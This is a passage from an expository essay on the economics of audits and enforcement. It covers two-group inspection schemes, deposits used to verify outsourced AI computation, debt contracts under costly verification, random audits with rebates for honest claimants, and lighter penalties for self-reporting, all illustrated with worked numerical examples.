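An inspector who deals with the same people repeatedly can base the audit rate on what earlier audits found. Winston Harrington proposed such a scheme in 1988 to explain a puzzle about American environmental law. According to *Regulatory Dealing*, the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied a significant part of the time.

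Harrington's inspector divides firms into two groups. Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme in a laboratory with these numbers:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine | 10 | 150 |
| Effect of an audit | A violator moves to group 2 | A complier has a 90% chance of moving to group 1 |

Suppose compliance costs a firm 200 per period, so a violation saves it 200. This saving exceeds the expected fine in both groups, so a firm that considered only the current period would never comply.

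Now suppose that after each period there is a 90% chance of another. Consider a firm that violates in group 1 and complies in group 2. Let E₁ and E₂ be its expected total costs from each starting point. Then

E₁ = 10 + 0.9(0.8E₁ + 0.2E₂)

E₂ = 200 + 0.9(0.45E₁ + 0.55E₂).

The 0.45 is the 50% chance of an audit times the 90% chance of moving back. The solution is about 599 for a firm in group 1 and 877 for one in group 2. A firm that always violates expects to pay 1,000 or 1,500, depending on where it starts, and one that always complies expects to pay 2,000.

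In the current period, complying in group 2 costs the firm 50 more than the expected fine. But it gives the firm a 45% chance of returning to group 1, where its future costs are 277 lower. Allowing for the chance that there is no next period, this is worth about 112, which is more than the extra 50, so the firm does better to comply.

With these settings, firms in group 2 comply as long as compliance costs no more than 352.5, according to the formula in Friesen (2001), *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. This limit is higher than the maximum fine of 300. In a single encounter, no audit rate could deter a firm that gains 350 from a violation. The two-group scheme can deter it because a firm that keeps violating in group 2 also gives up its chance to escape future fines. If the chance of moving back is only 10%, the limit falls to 172.5, and a firm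 with a compliance cost of 200 never complies.

The drawback is that firms in group 1 always violate. In the example, a firm spends about 31% of its time in group 2 and complies only then. The scheme audits 29% of firms per period on average, more than necessary, because Cason and Gangadharan chose settings to give participants clear incentives rather than to minimize audits.

Friesen's formulas can be used to find the fewest audits each scheme needs to get the same 31% compliance from firms with a compliance cost of 200, when fines can't exceed 300. Announcing a permanent group and auditing two-thirds of it each period means auditing 20.5% of all firms. Harrington's scheme requires auditing about 15.5%, if the inspector sets the group 1 fine to zero and chooses the audit rates and the chance of return to minimize audits. Friesen proposes a variant that requires auditing about 9%, in which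 the inspector moves firms into group 2 at random, never audits group 1, and lets firms leave group 2 only after an audit finds them complying.

Neither two-group scheme saves anything if the goal is full compliance. Group 2 is no threat to a firm that always complies, so the expected fine in group 1 alone has to cover the firm's compliance cost. Friesen's variant also becomes impossible when the compliance target or the compliance cost is too high. The calculations assume that the inspector knows each firm's compliance cost.

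In the laboratory, students responded to the incentives less sharply than the theory predicts. With the numbers in the example, they should never have complied in group 1 and always complied in group 2, but Cason and Gangadharan observed compliance rates of 11% and 63%. Compliance did fall when it cost more and when the chance of returning to group 1 was lower. The experiment shows that such a scheme can induce costly compliance, but it doesn't show that the scheme explains the agency's record. *Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation, in which the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for more compliance elsewhere.

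Harsher versions can fail when audits are inaccurate. Joseph Greenberg's 1984 model adds a third group for habitual offenders, who can never leave it, and this greatly reduces violations when audits are accurate. Cason and Gangadharan point out that if audits sometimes find honest firms guilty, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the inspector has to audit all of them every period.

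The timing of audits can also depend on past reports. Ravikumar and Zhang (2011), in *Optimal Auditing and Insurance in a Dynamic Model of Tax Compliance*, consider taxpayers who start with a low income and at some random moment move permanently to a high one. A taxpayer can hide the change and keep paying the tax due on a low income. Under the best policy in their model, a taxpayer who reports a low income is guaranteed a fixed period without audits, after which the authority audits at random. Once an audit confirms the low income, a new audit-free period begins.

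In this model, people report honestly even when they are certain not to be audited, although predictable inspections invited cheating in nursing homes. The longer someone reports a low income, the less favorably the authority treats them, so hiding a high income becomes steadily less worthwhile. This also hurts people who really are poor, and the harm grows over time. An audit that confirms the low income lets the authority undo the harm. Since an audit costs the same whenever it happens, the authority waits until the harm is large enough to justify one. Audits are rarer when they cost more or when incomes vary less.

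This result depends on the penalty having no cap. Ravikumar and Zhang contrast their model, in which the authority can make a taxpayer's prospects as bad as it likes, with a 2007 model by Latchezar Popov that limits how bad those prospects can get. The authority can't further punish a taxpayer who is already at that limit, so an audit can't deter them from lying.

### Deposits

An inspector can sometimes raise the cap by requiring claimants to pay a deposit in advance, which a liar can't spend or leave with. Deposits are little help to a benefits office whose claimants have hardly any savings, but they suit businesses. Some recent schemes for checking outsourced AI computation rely on them.

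A customer who pays to run a large AI model on a stranger's server may get the output of a smaller, cheaper model and be unable to tell. Here the server is the claimant and the output is its report. An auditor runs the same request on another machine and compares the results.

In Zhang and Wang (2024), *Proof of Sampling*, a network picks a server at random to do the computation and, with probability p, picks another to repeat it. Let C be the cost of the computation, R the payment for it, and S the penalty taken from a server that returns a false result. A cheating server saves C. If caught, it loses the payment and the penalty, R + S. The second server might belong to the same owner and cover up the fraud, so let r be the share of the network that one owner controls. Honesty is then the only equilibrium if

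p(1 − r)(R + S) > C, or **p > C/((1 − r)(R + S)).**

This is the familiar honesty condition. The gain from cheating is the computing cost C, the whole penalty is the lost payment R plus an added penalty S, and collusion lowers the detection rate. In Zhang and Wang's example, the payment is 1.2 times the computing cost, the added penalty is 150 times that cost, and one owner controls 10% of the network. Repeating 0.735% of computations is then enough to deter cheating. If cheaters lost only the payment, about 93% of computations would have to be repeated.

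The low figure applies only if a cheating server gains nothing except the saved computing cost. If a false answer is also worth 50 times that cost to the server, perhaps because it influences a trade, Zhang and Wang's general theorem requires an audit rate of about 28%. They also assume that two servers' results match only if both servers are honest or they are colluding, and that a vote of the network settles disputes correctly. Honest servers must also produce identical results, so the network fixes the random seed and the arithmetic.

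EigenAI, which Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe in *EigenAI*, runs checks only when someone asks for them. An operator posts a deposit, runs the model, and publishes an encrypted record of the request and the output. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the result. A committee then repeats the computation, and the operator loses the deposit if the outputs differ. If G is the most an operator can gain from a false output, S the deposit at risk, and π the probability of a challenge, cheating doesn't pay when

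(1 − π)G − πS < 0, or **π > G/(G + S).**

The formula has the same form as Jaag's, because S again leaves out the lost gain.

It also assumes that repeated runs match exactly. In tests on one type of chip, all 10,000 runs matched, but outputs from two different types never did, so the committee has to use the same hardware as the operator. The other assumptions are that the published records remain available, the secure hardware that decrypts them works as intended, and at least two-thirds of the money deposited by committee members belongs to honest ones.

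Zhang and Wang's network fixes its own audit rate, but in EigenAI π depends on how often people choose to challenge results. EigenAI also allows spot checks by a few randomly chosen members, but the operator loses the deposit only if someone follows up with a full challenge. Ribeiro Alves and colleagues intend the system for uses such as settling insurance claims and prediction markets, where a false output could be worth far more than the computation. If a false ruling would bring an operator 1,000,000 and the deposit is 150,000, the probability of a challenge has to exceed 87% to deter it.

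## Border and Sobel: audit rates that depend on the report

An inspector can also let the audit rate depend on the report. People who hide wealth report less than they have, so a low report could come from many kinds of liar and a very high one from hardly any. Economists first worked out rules of this kind for lenders, because a borrower who would rather not repay can always claim not to have the money. Under the earliest rules, the lender always audited certain reports and never audited the others.

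### Auditing every report below a cutoff

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, set out to explain why firms so often borrow on fixed terms. A typical bond pays a fixed sum unless the firm goes bankrupt, even though investors in a risky project could spread the risk by agreeing to receive more when it does well and less when it does badly. Townsend's explanation was that only the firm sees how the project turned out, and others need a costly audit to find out. Economists call this situation costly state verification.

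In Townsend's main model, a contract lists the project returns that lead to an audit and the payment due for each return. For firms to report honestly, the payments must meet two conditions. Every return that doesn't lead to an audit must carry the same payment, because otherwise a firm would always report the unaudited return with the lowest payment. And a firm whose return leads to an audit must pay less than that fixed sum, including the cost of the audit, which the firm bears in this model. Otherwise it would claim a better return and avoid the audit.

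Under fairly general assumptions, the best such contract requires an audit of every return below a cutoff and none above it. It resembles a bond, where the firm pays what it promised unless times are bad, in which case it defaults, opens its books and pays less. Townsend points out that the same mathematics describes an insurance policy with a deductible, where the policyholder absorbs small losses without filing a claim and proves the damage only when the loss is large.

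Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, showed that in a simple model of borrowing and lending the best contract is the standard debt contract. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and if the borrower can't pay it, the lender verifies what the borrower has and takes all of it. Leaving a bankrupt borrower with some money would require a higher fixed sum to make up the difference, so more borrowers would default and need an audit. In Townsend's model the firm owner is risk-averse, so the investor does leave a bankrupt owner with something. Gale and Hellwig also found that when costly bankruptcy is possible, firms invest less than they would if everyone could see their returns.

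The lender has to audit every default, just as a benefit office that could only recover its money would have to audit every claim. Suppose the debt is 150, and a borrower with 120 reports having only 100. An honest borrower would lose all 120. The lie saves 20 if the lender doesn't audit, and an audit can only take back that 20, because the borrower has nothing else.

A contract can produce the same pattern by limiting the penalty to the amount underpaid. Ball and Pekkarinen (2024), in *Optimal Auction Design with Contingent Payments and Costly Verification*, give the example of Cardiva Medical, which in 2017 agreed to buy assets from a developer of medical devices for $100,000 and a 5% royalty on sales, capped at $7.5 million. The seller may audit Cardiva's sales reports, and Cardiva has to pay any shortfall an audit finds. In Ball and Pekkarinen's model, a seller in this position should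 audit every buyer who reports owing less than the royalty cap and no buyer who pays the cap in full. The cap saves money on audits because sales beyond $150 million don't change what Cardiva owes. A seller should set a lower cap when audits cost more, for example because the buyer is in another country.

When several buyers compete, the one who expects the highest sales should pay the most upfront and face the lowest cap on royalties, and so the fewest audits. Under the best contract all reports are true, so the seller gains nothing by auditing the most suspicious ones, such as a report of poor sales from a buyer who expected to do well. The audits serve only to make a royalty workable, and a buyer who expects high sales will pay more upfront in exchange for a low cap.

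Tax authorities could use cutoffs too. Caltech's *The Tax Compliance* described in 1986 Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde's analysis of an authority that announces it will audit everyone who reports an income below a cutoff. People with lower incomes then tell the truth because an audit is certain, so the authority, oddly, spends its whole audit budget on people who have no reason to lie. People with higher incomes can safely report the cutoff. Reinganum and Wilde found that this raises more revenue at less cost than auditing a random selection of all returns.

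### Leaving people something to lose

Townsend also gave an argument against audits that are certain to happen. Suppose a project can have only two returns, and the contract requires an audit whenever the firm reports the low one. A firm that has the high return but reports the low one will lose everything, which is much worse than paying the agreed sum. This threat is stronger than it needs to be to keep the firm honest, so the investor can audit a little less often. Townsend called this result a major criticism of contracts that make audits certain.

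The saving can be large. Suppose a claimant has 100, 200 or 300, and the inspector wants to collect 150 from those who have it and 100 from the rest. If the inspector audits every report of 100, someone with 200 who makes that report loses 200 instead of 150. If the inspector audits only half of these reports, the liar is equally likely to lose 200 or pay 100, for an average of 150, the same as an honest claimant would pay. Someone with 300 would lose 200 on average by the same lie, so the inspector can remove the gain from lying with half as many audits.

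The borrower who had 120 and owed 150 kept nothing by being honest, but in the new example an honest claimant with 200 keeps 50. A caught liar loses this 50 as well as the amount hidden. When the penalty can't exceed a person's wealth, the inspector can audit at random only if honest people keep some of that wealth.

Townsend guessed that the best audit rate would fall, or at least not rise, as the reported return increased, and might reach zero for high returns. He could not prove this because the conditions for honest reporting were too complicated.

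### Border and Sobel's results

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out the general pattern for an inspector and a claimant who are both indifferent to risk. The inspector wants to collect as much money as possible but doesn't know how much the claimant has. For each possible report, it chooses an audit rate, a payment due if there is no audit, and a payment due after one. It can use only money as an incentive. It can take everything the claimant has but no more, and it can never leave the claimant with more than they started with. A rebate to an honest claimant can therefore return at most what the claimant has paid.

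An earlier version, *A Theory of Auditing and Plunder* (Border and Sobel, 1985), presents the inspector as the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and then extends the analysis to "optimal plundering". The term "plundering" fits the model well, because the model gives no weight to the claimant's welfare.

The rule that brings in the most money depends on how many people have each level of wealth. Border and Sobel instead describe all the efficient rules. A rule is efficient if the inspector can't collect more from anyone, or audit any report less often, without collecting less from someone else or auditing some other report more often. They find that under efficient rules, people who report more wealth owe more before an audit and are audited less often. In general, the inspector audits at random and gives rebates to people who are audited and found honest.

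The audit rate falls as reported wealth rises, for two reasons. First, fewer people could gain by falsely making a higher report. Everyone with more than 100 could falsely report 100, but nobody can gain by falsely reporting the highest possible wealth. Second, a liar saves less by making a higher report.

Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, restate the model in a form that makes the audit rates easy to calculate. Claimants first hand over the whole amount they report, so nobody can report more than they have. The inspector then audits with the probability set for that report. If an audit finds hidden wealth, the inspector takes everything. Otherwise, the inspector refunds part of the money, and the refund can depend on whether the claimant was audited.

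### An example with three levels of wealth

Suppose again that claimants have 100, 200 or 300, and that the inspector wants to collect 100, 150 and 180 from them on average. It has no money of its own to pay out. The efficient rule is:

| Reported wealth | Audit rate | Payment if not audited | Payment if audited and honest | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 10% | 166.67 | 0 | 150 |
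| 300 | 0% | 180 | – | 180 |

A claimant who reports 200 has a 90% chance of paying 166.67 and a 10% chance of an audit. If the audit confirms the report, the inspector returns everything. A truthful claimant therefore pays an average of 0.9 × 166.67, or 150.

Three lies are possible, because people can only report less than they have:

| True wealth | False report | Average loss from lying | Average payment if honest |
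|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 | 150 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 100 = 200 | 180 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 166.67 = 180 | 180 |

No false report lowers a person's expected payment, though two leave it unchanged. Auditing reports of 100 any less often would tempt people with 200 to report 100, and auditing reports of 200 any less often would tempt people with 300 to report 200. An inspector who wanted a safety margin would audit both reports slightly more often.

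Without the rebate, claimants who report 200 would pay 150 whether or not the inspector audited them. If the audit rate for this report were p, a claimant with 300 who made it would lose 300p + 150(1 − p) on average. This is at least 180 only if p is at least 0.2. The rebate therefore halves the audit rate needed for the middle report. If equal numbers of people had each level of wealth, it would reduce the total number of audits by one seventh.

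The rebate works because liars never receive it. It is funded by charging unaudited claimants 166.67 instead of 150, so an honest claimant with 200 still pays 150 on average, but a liar who escapes an audit pays the full 166.67. In the honesty condition, the gain from falsely reporting 200 is the honest payment of 180 less the payment due without an audit, so the rebate cuts this gain from 30 to 13.33. The penalty also falls, from 150 to 133.33, because a liar has less left to lose after paying the higher charge. The gain falls by a much larger proportion than the penalty, so the required audit rate, g/S, drops from 20% to 10%.

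The inspector cannot give a rebate to people who report 100. To collect all of their money on average, it has to take everything from them whether or not it audits them.

### Two lower bounds on the audit rate

Kattwinkel and Preusser show that two separate limits determine every efficient audit rate. R(x) is the average payment the inspector wants from someone with wealth x, and p(y) is the audit rate when someone reports y.

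One limit arises because the inspector can't charge an unaudited claimant more than the amount reported. Someone who has x but reports y loses x if audited and at most y otherwise. To deter the lie, the inspector needs

p(y)x + (1 − p(y))y ≥ R(x),

which rearranges to

**p(y) ≥ (R(x) − y)/(x − y).**

We can call this the wealth bound. It is the honesty condition with the unaudited payment set as high as possible. The gain from the lie is then R(x) − y, and the penalty is the hidden wealth, x − y.

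The other limit arises because rebates can't exceed what the claimant has paid. Honest people who have y pay R(y) on average. The inspector would like to collect all of this from the claimants it doesn't audit, since liars who escape an audit pay the same amount. The most it can do is return everything to the honest claimants it audits. The unaudited payment, multiplied by the chance of not being audited, then equals R(y). A liar with x loses p(y)x + R(y) on average, and this has to be at least R(x), so

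**p(y) ≥ (R(x) − R(y))/x.**

This is the rebate bound. Both bounds have to hold for every level of wealth x above y, and the efficient audit rate is the largest of the resulting values, or zero if none is positive. In the example, the values are:

| Report | True wealth of the liar | Wealth bound | Rebate bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 300 | 40% | 26.7% |
| 200 | 300 | none | 10% |

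For reports of 100, the wealth bound for people with 200 is the largest value. People with 300 would gain more from this lie, but they would lose more if caught, so a lower rate deters them. For reports of 200, the wealth bound has no effect. If the inspector could charge unaudited claimants the full 200, nobody with 300 would want to make this report, because honesty costs only 180. But honest people with 200 would then pay too much on average, unless the inspector could give very large rebates.

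An inspector with its own money could pay larger rebates. If it can add as much as T to what it returns, the rebate bound becomes (R(x) − R(y))/(x + T). With 100 of outside money, the audit rate for reports of 200 falls from 10% to 7.5%. An honest claimant whom the inspector audits gets back all 200 plus another 100, while those it doesn't audit pay about 170.

With outside funds of 2,700, the audit rate falls to 1%, and unaudited claimants pay about 179. The average payment is still 150, so the bonus costs the inspector nothing on average. Becker similarly argued for rare checks and large penalties, but here the inspector increases the reward for honesty because it can't increase the penalty for lying.

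Outside money doesn't reduce the audit rate for reports of 100, because it doesn't change the wealth bound. The inspector already takes everything from people who report 100, so it can't charge the unaudited ones more in exchange for a bonus to the audited ones.

### Which refund comes first

An inspector who doesn't want to take all of honest claimants' money can give a rebate to those who are audited or charge less to those who aren't. Border and Sobel's results include both methods, and Kattwinkel and Preusser add the order in which an efficient inspector uses them.

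The inspector charges unaudited claimants everything they reported until the rebate has reached its maximum, and only then reduces the charge. A lower charge makes the report more attractive to liars, who pay the same charge if they escape an audit, while a larger rebate benefits only honest claimants.

The three-wealth example skips the intermediate stage, when the rebate is only partial. To see it, suppose that some people have 150 and that the inspector wants to collect 130 from them on average. The formulas now give:

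| Reported wealth | Audit rate | Payment if not audited | Payment if audited and honest | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 20% | 150 | 50 | 130 |
| 200 | 10% | 166.67 | 0 | 150 |
| 300 | 0% | 180 | – | 180 |

At a reported wealth of 100, there is no rebate. At 150, unaudited claimants still pay everything they reported, but honest claimants get 100 back after an audit. At 200, the rebate is complete, so the inspector has to charge unaudited claimants less than they reported. Kattwinkel and Preusser prove that the switch from charging the full reported amount to charging less happens only once as reported wealth rises. The wealth bound determines the audit rate below the switch, and the rebate bound determines it above.

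The audit rate for reports of 100 has risen from 50% to 60%, because people with 150 have less to lose than people with 200. An honest person with 150 keeps only 20 on average, so to deter them from reporting 100, the inspector has to make the lie cost 130 on average. A 60% audit rate does this, since 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 100 = 130.

Border and Sobel assume that every audit costs the same. Kattwinkel and Preusser's results hold for any cost that rises with the audit rate, including one that rises faster as audits become more likely. In a longer paper, *The Division of Surplus and the Burden of Proof*, Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025) let claimants prove their own wealth at a cost. The inspector then has more instruments and again exhausts them in a fixed order, which divides the possible levels of wealth into five ranges. The inspector's own effort to find proof still falls steadily as wealth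 rises. The claimant's effort falls at first, then alternately rises and falls from one range to the next.

### Objections to rebates

In the three-wealth example, one honest person with 200 can pay 166.67 while another with the same wealth, audited by chance, pays nothing. Border doubted that governments would ever accept this. Border told Caltech that it might not be fair to "throw the dice and give certain people rebates for telling the truth". Lawmakers were also unlikely to reward people for doing what good citizens ought to do anyway. And only some income classes would qualify for rebates, depending on how income was distributed.

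An inspector who accepts these objections can charge everyone with 200 the same 150 and audit 20% of them instead of 10%. If an audit costs 40, this adds an average of 4 in audit costs for each person with 200. Whether equal treatment is worth the extra cost is a political question, but the cost is fairly small in this example.

The model also gives the inspector more power than a real tax authority has. Congress sets American tax rates and fines, and the IRS controls only the audits. Income comes in several forms with different rules, and an audit often can't establish beyond dispute what someone earned. Border told the Los Angeles Times, in *Reward for Truth on a 1040 Could Pay, Study Finds*, that the model was "an extremely polar case" and not a picture of the actual tax system. The inspector must also commit to carrying out the audits, since every one of them falls on an honest person.

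Most people would also dislike the gamble between paying 166.67 and paying nothing. If claimants are risk-averse, the model no longer guarantees that a rebate leaves honest claimants no worse off, although Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png later found a different reason to reward honesty in that case.

### When certain audits are good enough

Border and Sobel's results allow for rules that audit some reports with certainty. Kattwinkel and Preusser show that when wealth can take any value within a range, an efficient rule without random audits always collects the same amounts as a debt contract. The inspector sets a fixed sum, takes everything from people who have less, and audits all of them. Such a rule is efficient because the inspector can't audit less often without collecting less from someone. Whether it is also the most profitable depends on the cost of an audit and how wealth is distributed.

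The three levels of wealth can illustrate this choice. Suppose equal numbers of people have 100, 200 and 300, each audit costs 160, and the inspector wants the largest revenue after paying for audits. Its options include three rules without random audits, and the best random one:

| Rule | Average payments at 100, 200 and 300 | Audit rates | Net revenue per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 100, 100, 100 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100.00 |
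| Audit all reports of 100 | 100, 200, 200 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 113.33 |
| Audit all reports below 300 | 100, 200, 300 | 100%, 100%, 0% | 93.33 |
| Random audits | 100, 160, 220 | 60%, 20%, 0% | 117.33 |

Under the random rule, people with 200 pay everything if the inspector doesn't audit them and nothing if it does. The rule collects 160 per person, against about 167 under the best rule with non-random audits, but it needs a fifth fewer audits. After audit costs, it raises 4 more per person, or about 3.5%.

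In this example, random audits are the best choice only if an audit costs between 100 and 225. If an audit costs less than that, the inspector does best by auditing every report below 300 and taking everything each person has. If it costs more, the inspector should charge everyone 100 and never audit.

Random auditing seems to offer similarly small gains in loan contracts. *How Good Are Standard Debt Contracts?* studies lenders who can audit either at random or with certainty, and finds that the best contracts are usually not standard debt. With realistic parameter values, however, the loss from using standard debt instead is extremely small. Even a modest cost of running a random scheme could therefore make standard debt the better choice.

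Disputes are another reason to prefer debt. Duncan and Nolan (2017), in *Disputes, Debt and Equity*, consider firms that may contest an audit's findings about their revenue. They find that the prospect of disputes favors contracts with limited penalties and no random audits, even when the lender could commit to auditing at random. This moves the best contract away from giving investors a share of the revenue and toward standard debt.

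## Mookherjee and Png: risk-averse claimants and rewards for honesty

Border and Sobel's rebates turn an honest report into a gamble, which does no harm if people care only about their average payoff. In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989), Mookherjee and Png studied claimants who dislike risk. Their inspector is a government that wants to redistribute income but must pay for an audit to learn what a person earns. For each income a person might report, it chooses an audit rate, a tax or transfer for people it doesn't audit, and another for people it audits and finds honest. A person caught lying can lose at most everything they have.

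The model also covers insurance, because an insurer, like the government, pays out to people who say that their income is low.

Mookherjee and Png found that, in very general circumstances, the inspector should audit some reports at random and should treat honest people better if it audits them than if it doesn't.

### Why certain audits waste money

Suppose half the population has an income of 100 and the other half has 400, and satisfaction is the square root of the money a person ends up with. The government takes 100 from each rich person and gives 100 to each poor one, so the rich end up with 300 and the poor with 200. A rich person who claims to be poor and is not audited avoids the tax, collects the transfer and ends up with 500.

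If the government audits every claim of poverty, a rich liar ends up with nothing, while an honest rich person has a satisfaction of √300, or about 17.3. This is far more deterrence than the government needs. At an audit rate of p, a liar has a 1 − p chance of keeping 500, so honesty is at least as good if

(1 − p)√500 ≤ √300, or **p ≥ 1 − √(300/500) ≈ 22.5%.**

For people indifferent to risk, the required audit rate would be 40%, because the gain from this lie is 200 and the penalty is 500. If an audit costs 100, cutting the audit rate from 100% to 22.5% saves about 77 per poor person.

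Townsend had already criticized auditing with certainty for this kind of waste, and *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) applies the argument to insurers. As before, the saving is possible only if honest people have something to lose.

The required rate also depends on how bad it is to lose everything. If the law let a caught liar keep 100, the government would have to audit 41% of claims instead of 22.5%. If satisfaction were instead the logarithm of wealth, total loss would be infinitely bad and any audit rate above zero would be enough. The cap on the penalty would then not matter, and Becker's argument for extremely rare checks would apply again.

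Insurers rarely choose claims to audit at random. Dionne and colleagues observe that they tend to audit every claim that shows certain warning signs, or "red flags", and pay the others directly. An audit can still be random from the claimant's point of view, because claimants don't fully control which signs the insurer will see. Suppose a red flag appears on 25% of false claims of poverty and 5% of true ones. A government that audited every flagged claim would catch a quarter of liars, which is enough to deter them, and would audit only 5% of the honest poor.

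### The reward

Without red flags, the government in the example audits 22.5% of poor people, all of whom are telling the truth. Mookherjee and Png's result implies that it should give them more than the 100 it gives to poor people it doesn't audit.

Suppose the government cuts the unaudited transfer by a small amount d and raises the audited one by d(1 − p)/p, which keeps the average transfer the same. Write u for satisfaction and u′ for the extra satisfaction from one more unit of money. An honest poor person's average satisfaction changes by about

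−(1 − p)u′(200)d + p u′(200)d(1 − p)/p = 0.

The two terms cancel because a poor person starts with 200 in both cases, so a unit gained in one is worth as much as a unit lost in the other. A liar never collects the reward and has d less after escaping an audit. The first small step therefore leaves honest people almost as well off as before, but makes lying less attractive and allows a lower audit rate.

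Larger rewards expose honest people to more risk, so the government has to spend more on transfers to compensate them. The table gives the amounts per poor person when an audit costs 100. Honest people, rich and poor, are on average as satisfied in every row as in the first.

| Transfer without an audit | Transfer after an audit | Audit rate | Extra spent on transfers | Saved on audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
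| 100 | 100 | 22.54% | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 103.5 | 22.46% | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 95 | 118.1 | 22.15% | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 90 | 138.1 | 21.75% | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 80 | 185.0 | 20.94% | 1.99 | 1.60 |

Doubling the cut from 5 to 10 roughly doubles the saving on audits but quadruples the cost of the gamble. The best cut is between 8 and 9, with a transfer of a little over 130 after an audit. Border and Sobel had to cap rebates, but here the claimants' dislike of risk limits the reward without a cap.

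The reward yields a net saving of about 0.34 per poor person, or 1.5% of what the government spends on audits. Auditing at random instead of with certainty saved more than 200 times as much. The proportions would differ with other incomes and attitudes to risk, but an inspector in a similar position loses little by leaving out the reward.

### Whether audit rates fall with income

In Border and Sobel's model, the audit rate falls steadily as reported wealth rises. Mookherjee and Png asked whether this also holds for risk-averse claimants and found no guarantee that it does. A looser pattern is more common in the auditing literature, where efficient rules generally involve more audits of the reports that lead to lower payments, according to Kaplow and Shavell (1994) in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*.

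The two patterns agree if taxes rise with income. Suppose a third group has an income of 250 and neither pays tax nor receives a transfer. A rich person who claims to have 250 keeps 400 if unaudited. Auditing 13.4% of reports of 250 deters this lie, while reports of 100 require a rate of 22.5%. But if the middle group received 120, more than the poor receive, a successful liar would have 520, and the government would have to audit 24% of reports of 250.

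That schedule would be hard to defend as fair, but the inspector chooses transfers partly to save on audits, and the cheapest transfers don't always rise or fall steadily with income.

### An insurance contract with two deductibles

In *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing*, Fagart and Picard (1999) derived the best contract when an insurer audits at random. *Insurance Fraud in a Rothschild–Stiglitz World* describes the usual benchmark as Townsend's type of contract, which has a single deductible and audits that are certain rather than random.

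Fagart and Picard first consider policyholders with constant absolute risk aversion, who dislike a gamble of a given size equally however rich they are. The insurer should then pay only if the damage exceeds a threshold. On a verified claim, it pays the damage less a fixed deductible. On an unverified claim, it subtracts an additional deductible, which shrinks toward zero as the damage grows. For example, the insurer might pay 800 on a verified claim for damage of 1,000 and 750 on an unverified one, while for damage of 10,000 it might pay 9,800 and 9,790.

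The additional deductible is another form of Mookherjee and Png's reward, since honest policyholders receive more if the insurer checks them. It makes sense for the deductible to shrink as claims grow. Policyholders of this kind get very little satisfaction from extra money once they have gained a lot, so a liar who collects 9,800 for an invented accident would hardly notice losing another 50. Withholding 50 from a large claim would therefore deter almost no one, but it would hurt an honest victim as much as it would on a small claim, because the victim has suffered the damage and is no richer after a large claim than after a small one.

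The contract changes if people mind a given gamble less as they become richer, an assumption economists usually consider more realistic. Fagart and Picard found that it may then be best to pay something on small claims, and that the payment may not rise steadily with the damage.

### Lighter penalties for people who report themselves

An inspector can also reward honesty by punishing people less if they admit to an offense. Kaplow and Shavell study people who choose whether to commit a harmful act and then whether to report it. Those who confess pay a set penalty r, and the inspector doesn't check them. The inspector checks everyone else with probability p and imposes the penalty S on any offenders it finds.

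If people care only about the average penalty, offenders confess as long as r is no more than pS. If the authority sets r equal to pS, the average penalty for offending stays the same, so the same people offend as before, but the authority no longer has to check those who confess.

In the earlier example with harmful acts and a penalty cap of 200, the best policy was to check 40% of people at a cost of 20 each, which left 60% of the population offending. If the authority now charges 80 for a confession, all of these offenders confess, and it checks 40% of those who do not confess. This saves 4.80 per member of the population and raises welfare from 16 to 20.80.

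Confessions are even more valuable when the cap is low. In that example, checks weren't worth their cost with a cap of 40, because the authority had to spread them over everyone. If it instead charges 40 for a confession and checks everyone who doesn't confess, the 80% of people who gain more than 40 offend and confess. The authority then checks only the 20% whom the penalty deters. Per member of the population, the checks cost 4 and prevent offenses whose harm exceeds their gains by 16. Kaplow and Shavell prove that with self-reporting some enforcement is always worthwhile, however much a check costs.

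Risk-averse offenders will pay extra for certainty. The person with savings of 400 and square-root satisfaction would accept a certain penalty of up to 76 to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything. The treasury then collects 76 from each such offender rather than an average of 40, and the offender is no worse off. Polinsky and Shavell objected to very large fines because such fines impose too much risk on people who go on offending. With self-reporting and accurate checks, nobody pays the large fine, and Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the penalty for staying silent should be as large as possible even when people are risk-averse.

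When offenses differ in severity, some people may confess to a lesser one. If r is the penalty for the offense a person admits, R the highest penalty for any confession and S the most the authority can take in total, the required audit rate is

**p = (R − r)/(S − r).**

Suppose the authority charges 100 for admitting a serious offense and 50 for a minor one, and can take at most 1,000. It should check 10% of people who report no offense, about 5.3% of those who admit the minor one, and none of those who admit the serious one.

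Mistaken checks make self-reporting more valuable, because the authority has to check more often to maintain deterrence, so each confession saves it more. Kaplow and Shavell also point out an uncomfortable consequence of these mistakes, which is that if the scheme works, every guilty person confesses and the authority punishes only innocent people for false reports.

Processing confessions costs money too. In the example with a 40% audit rate, each confession saves 8 on checks, but the authority must collect a payment from every offender instead of 40% of them. Confessions are worthwhile only if collecting a payment costs less than about 13. Confessions save little where officers watch a whole road at once, because the police need as many officers whether or not some drivers admit to speeding. Kaplow and Shavell also think actual discounts for confessing are often too small. An offender who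 has one chance in ten of being caught needs a discount of about 90% to have a reason to confess.

### Why rewards are rare

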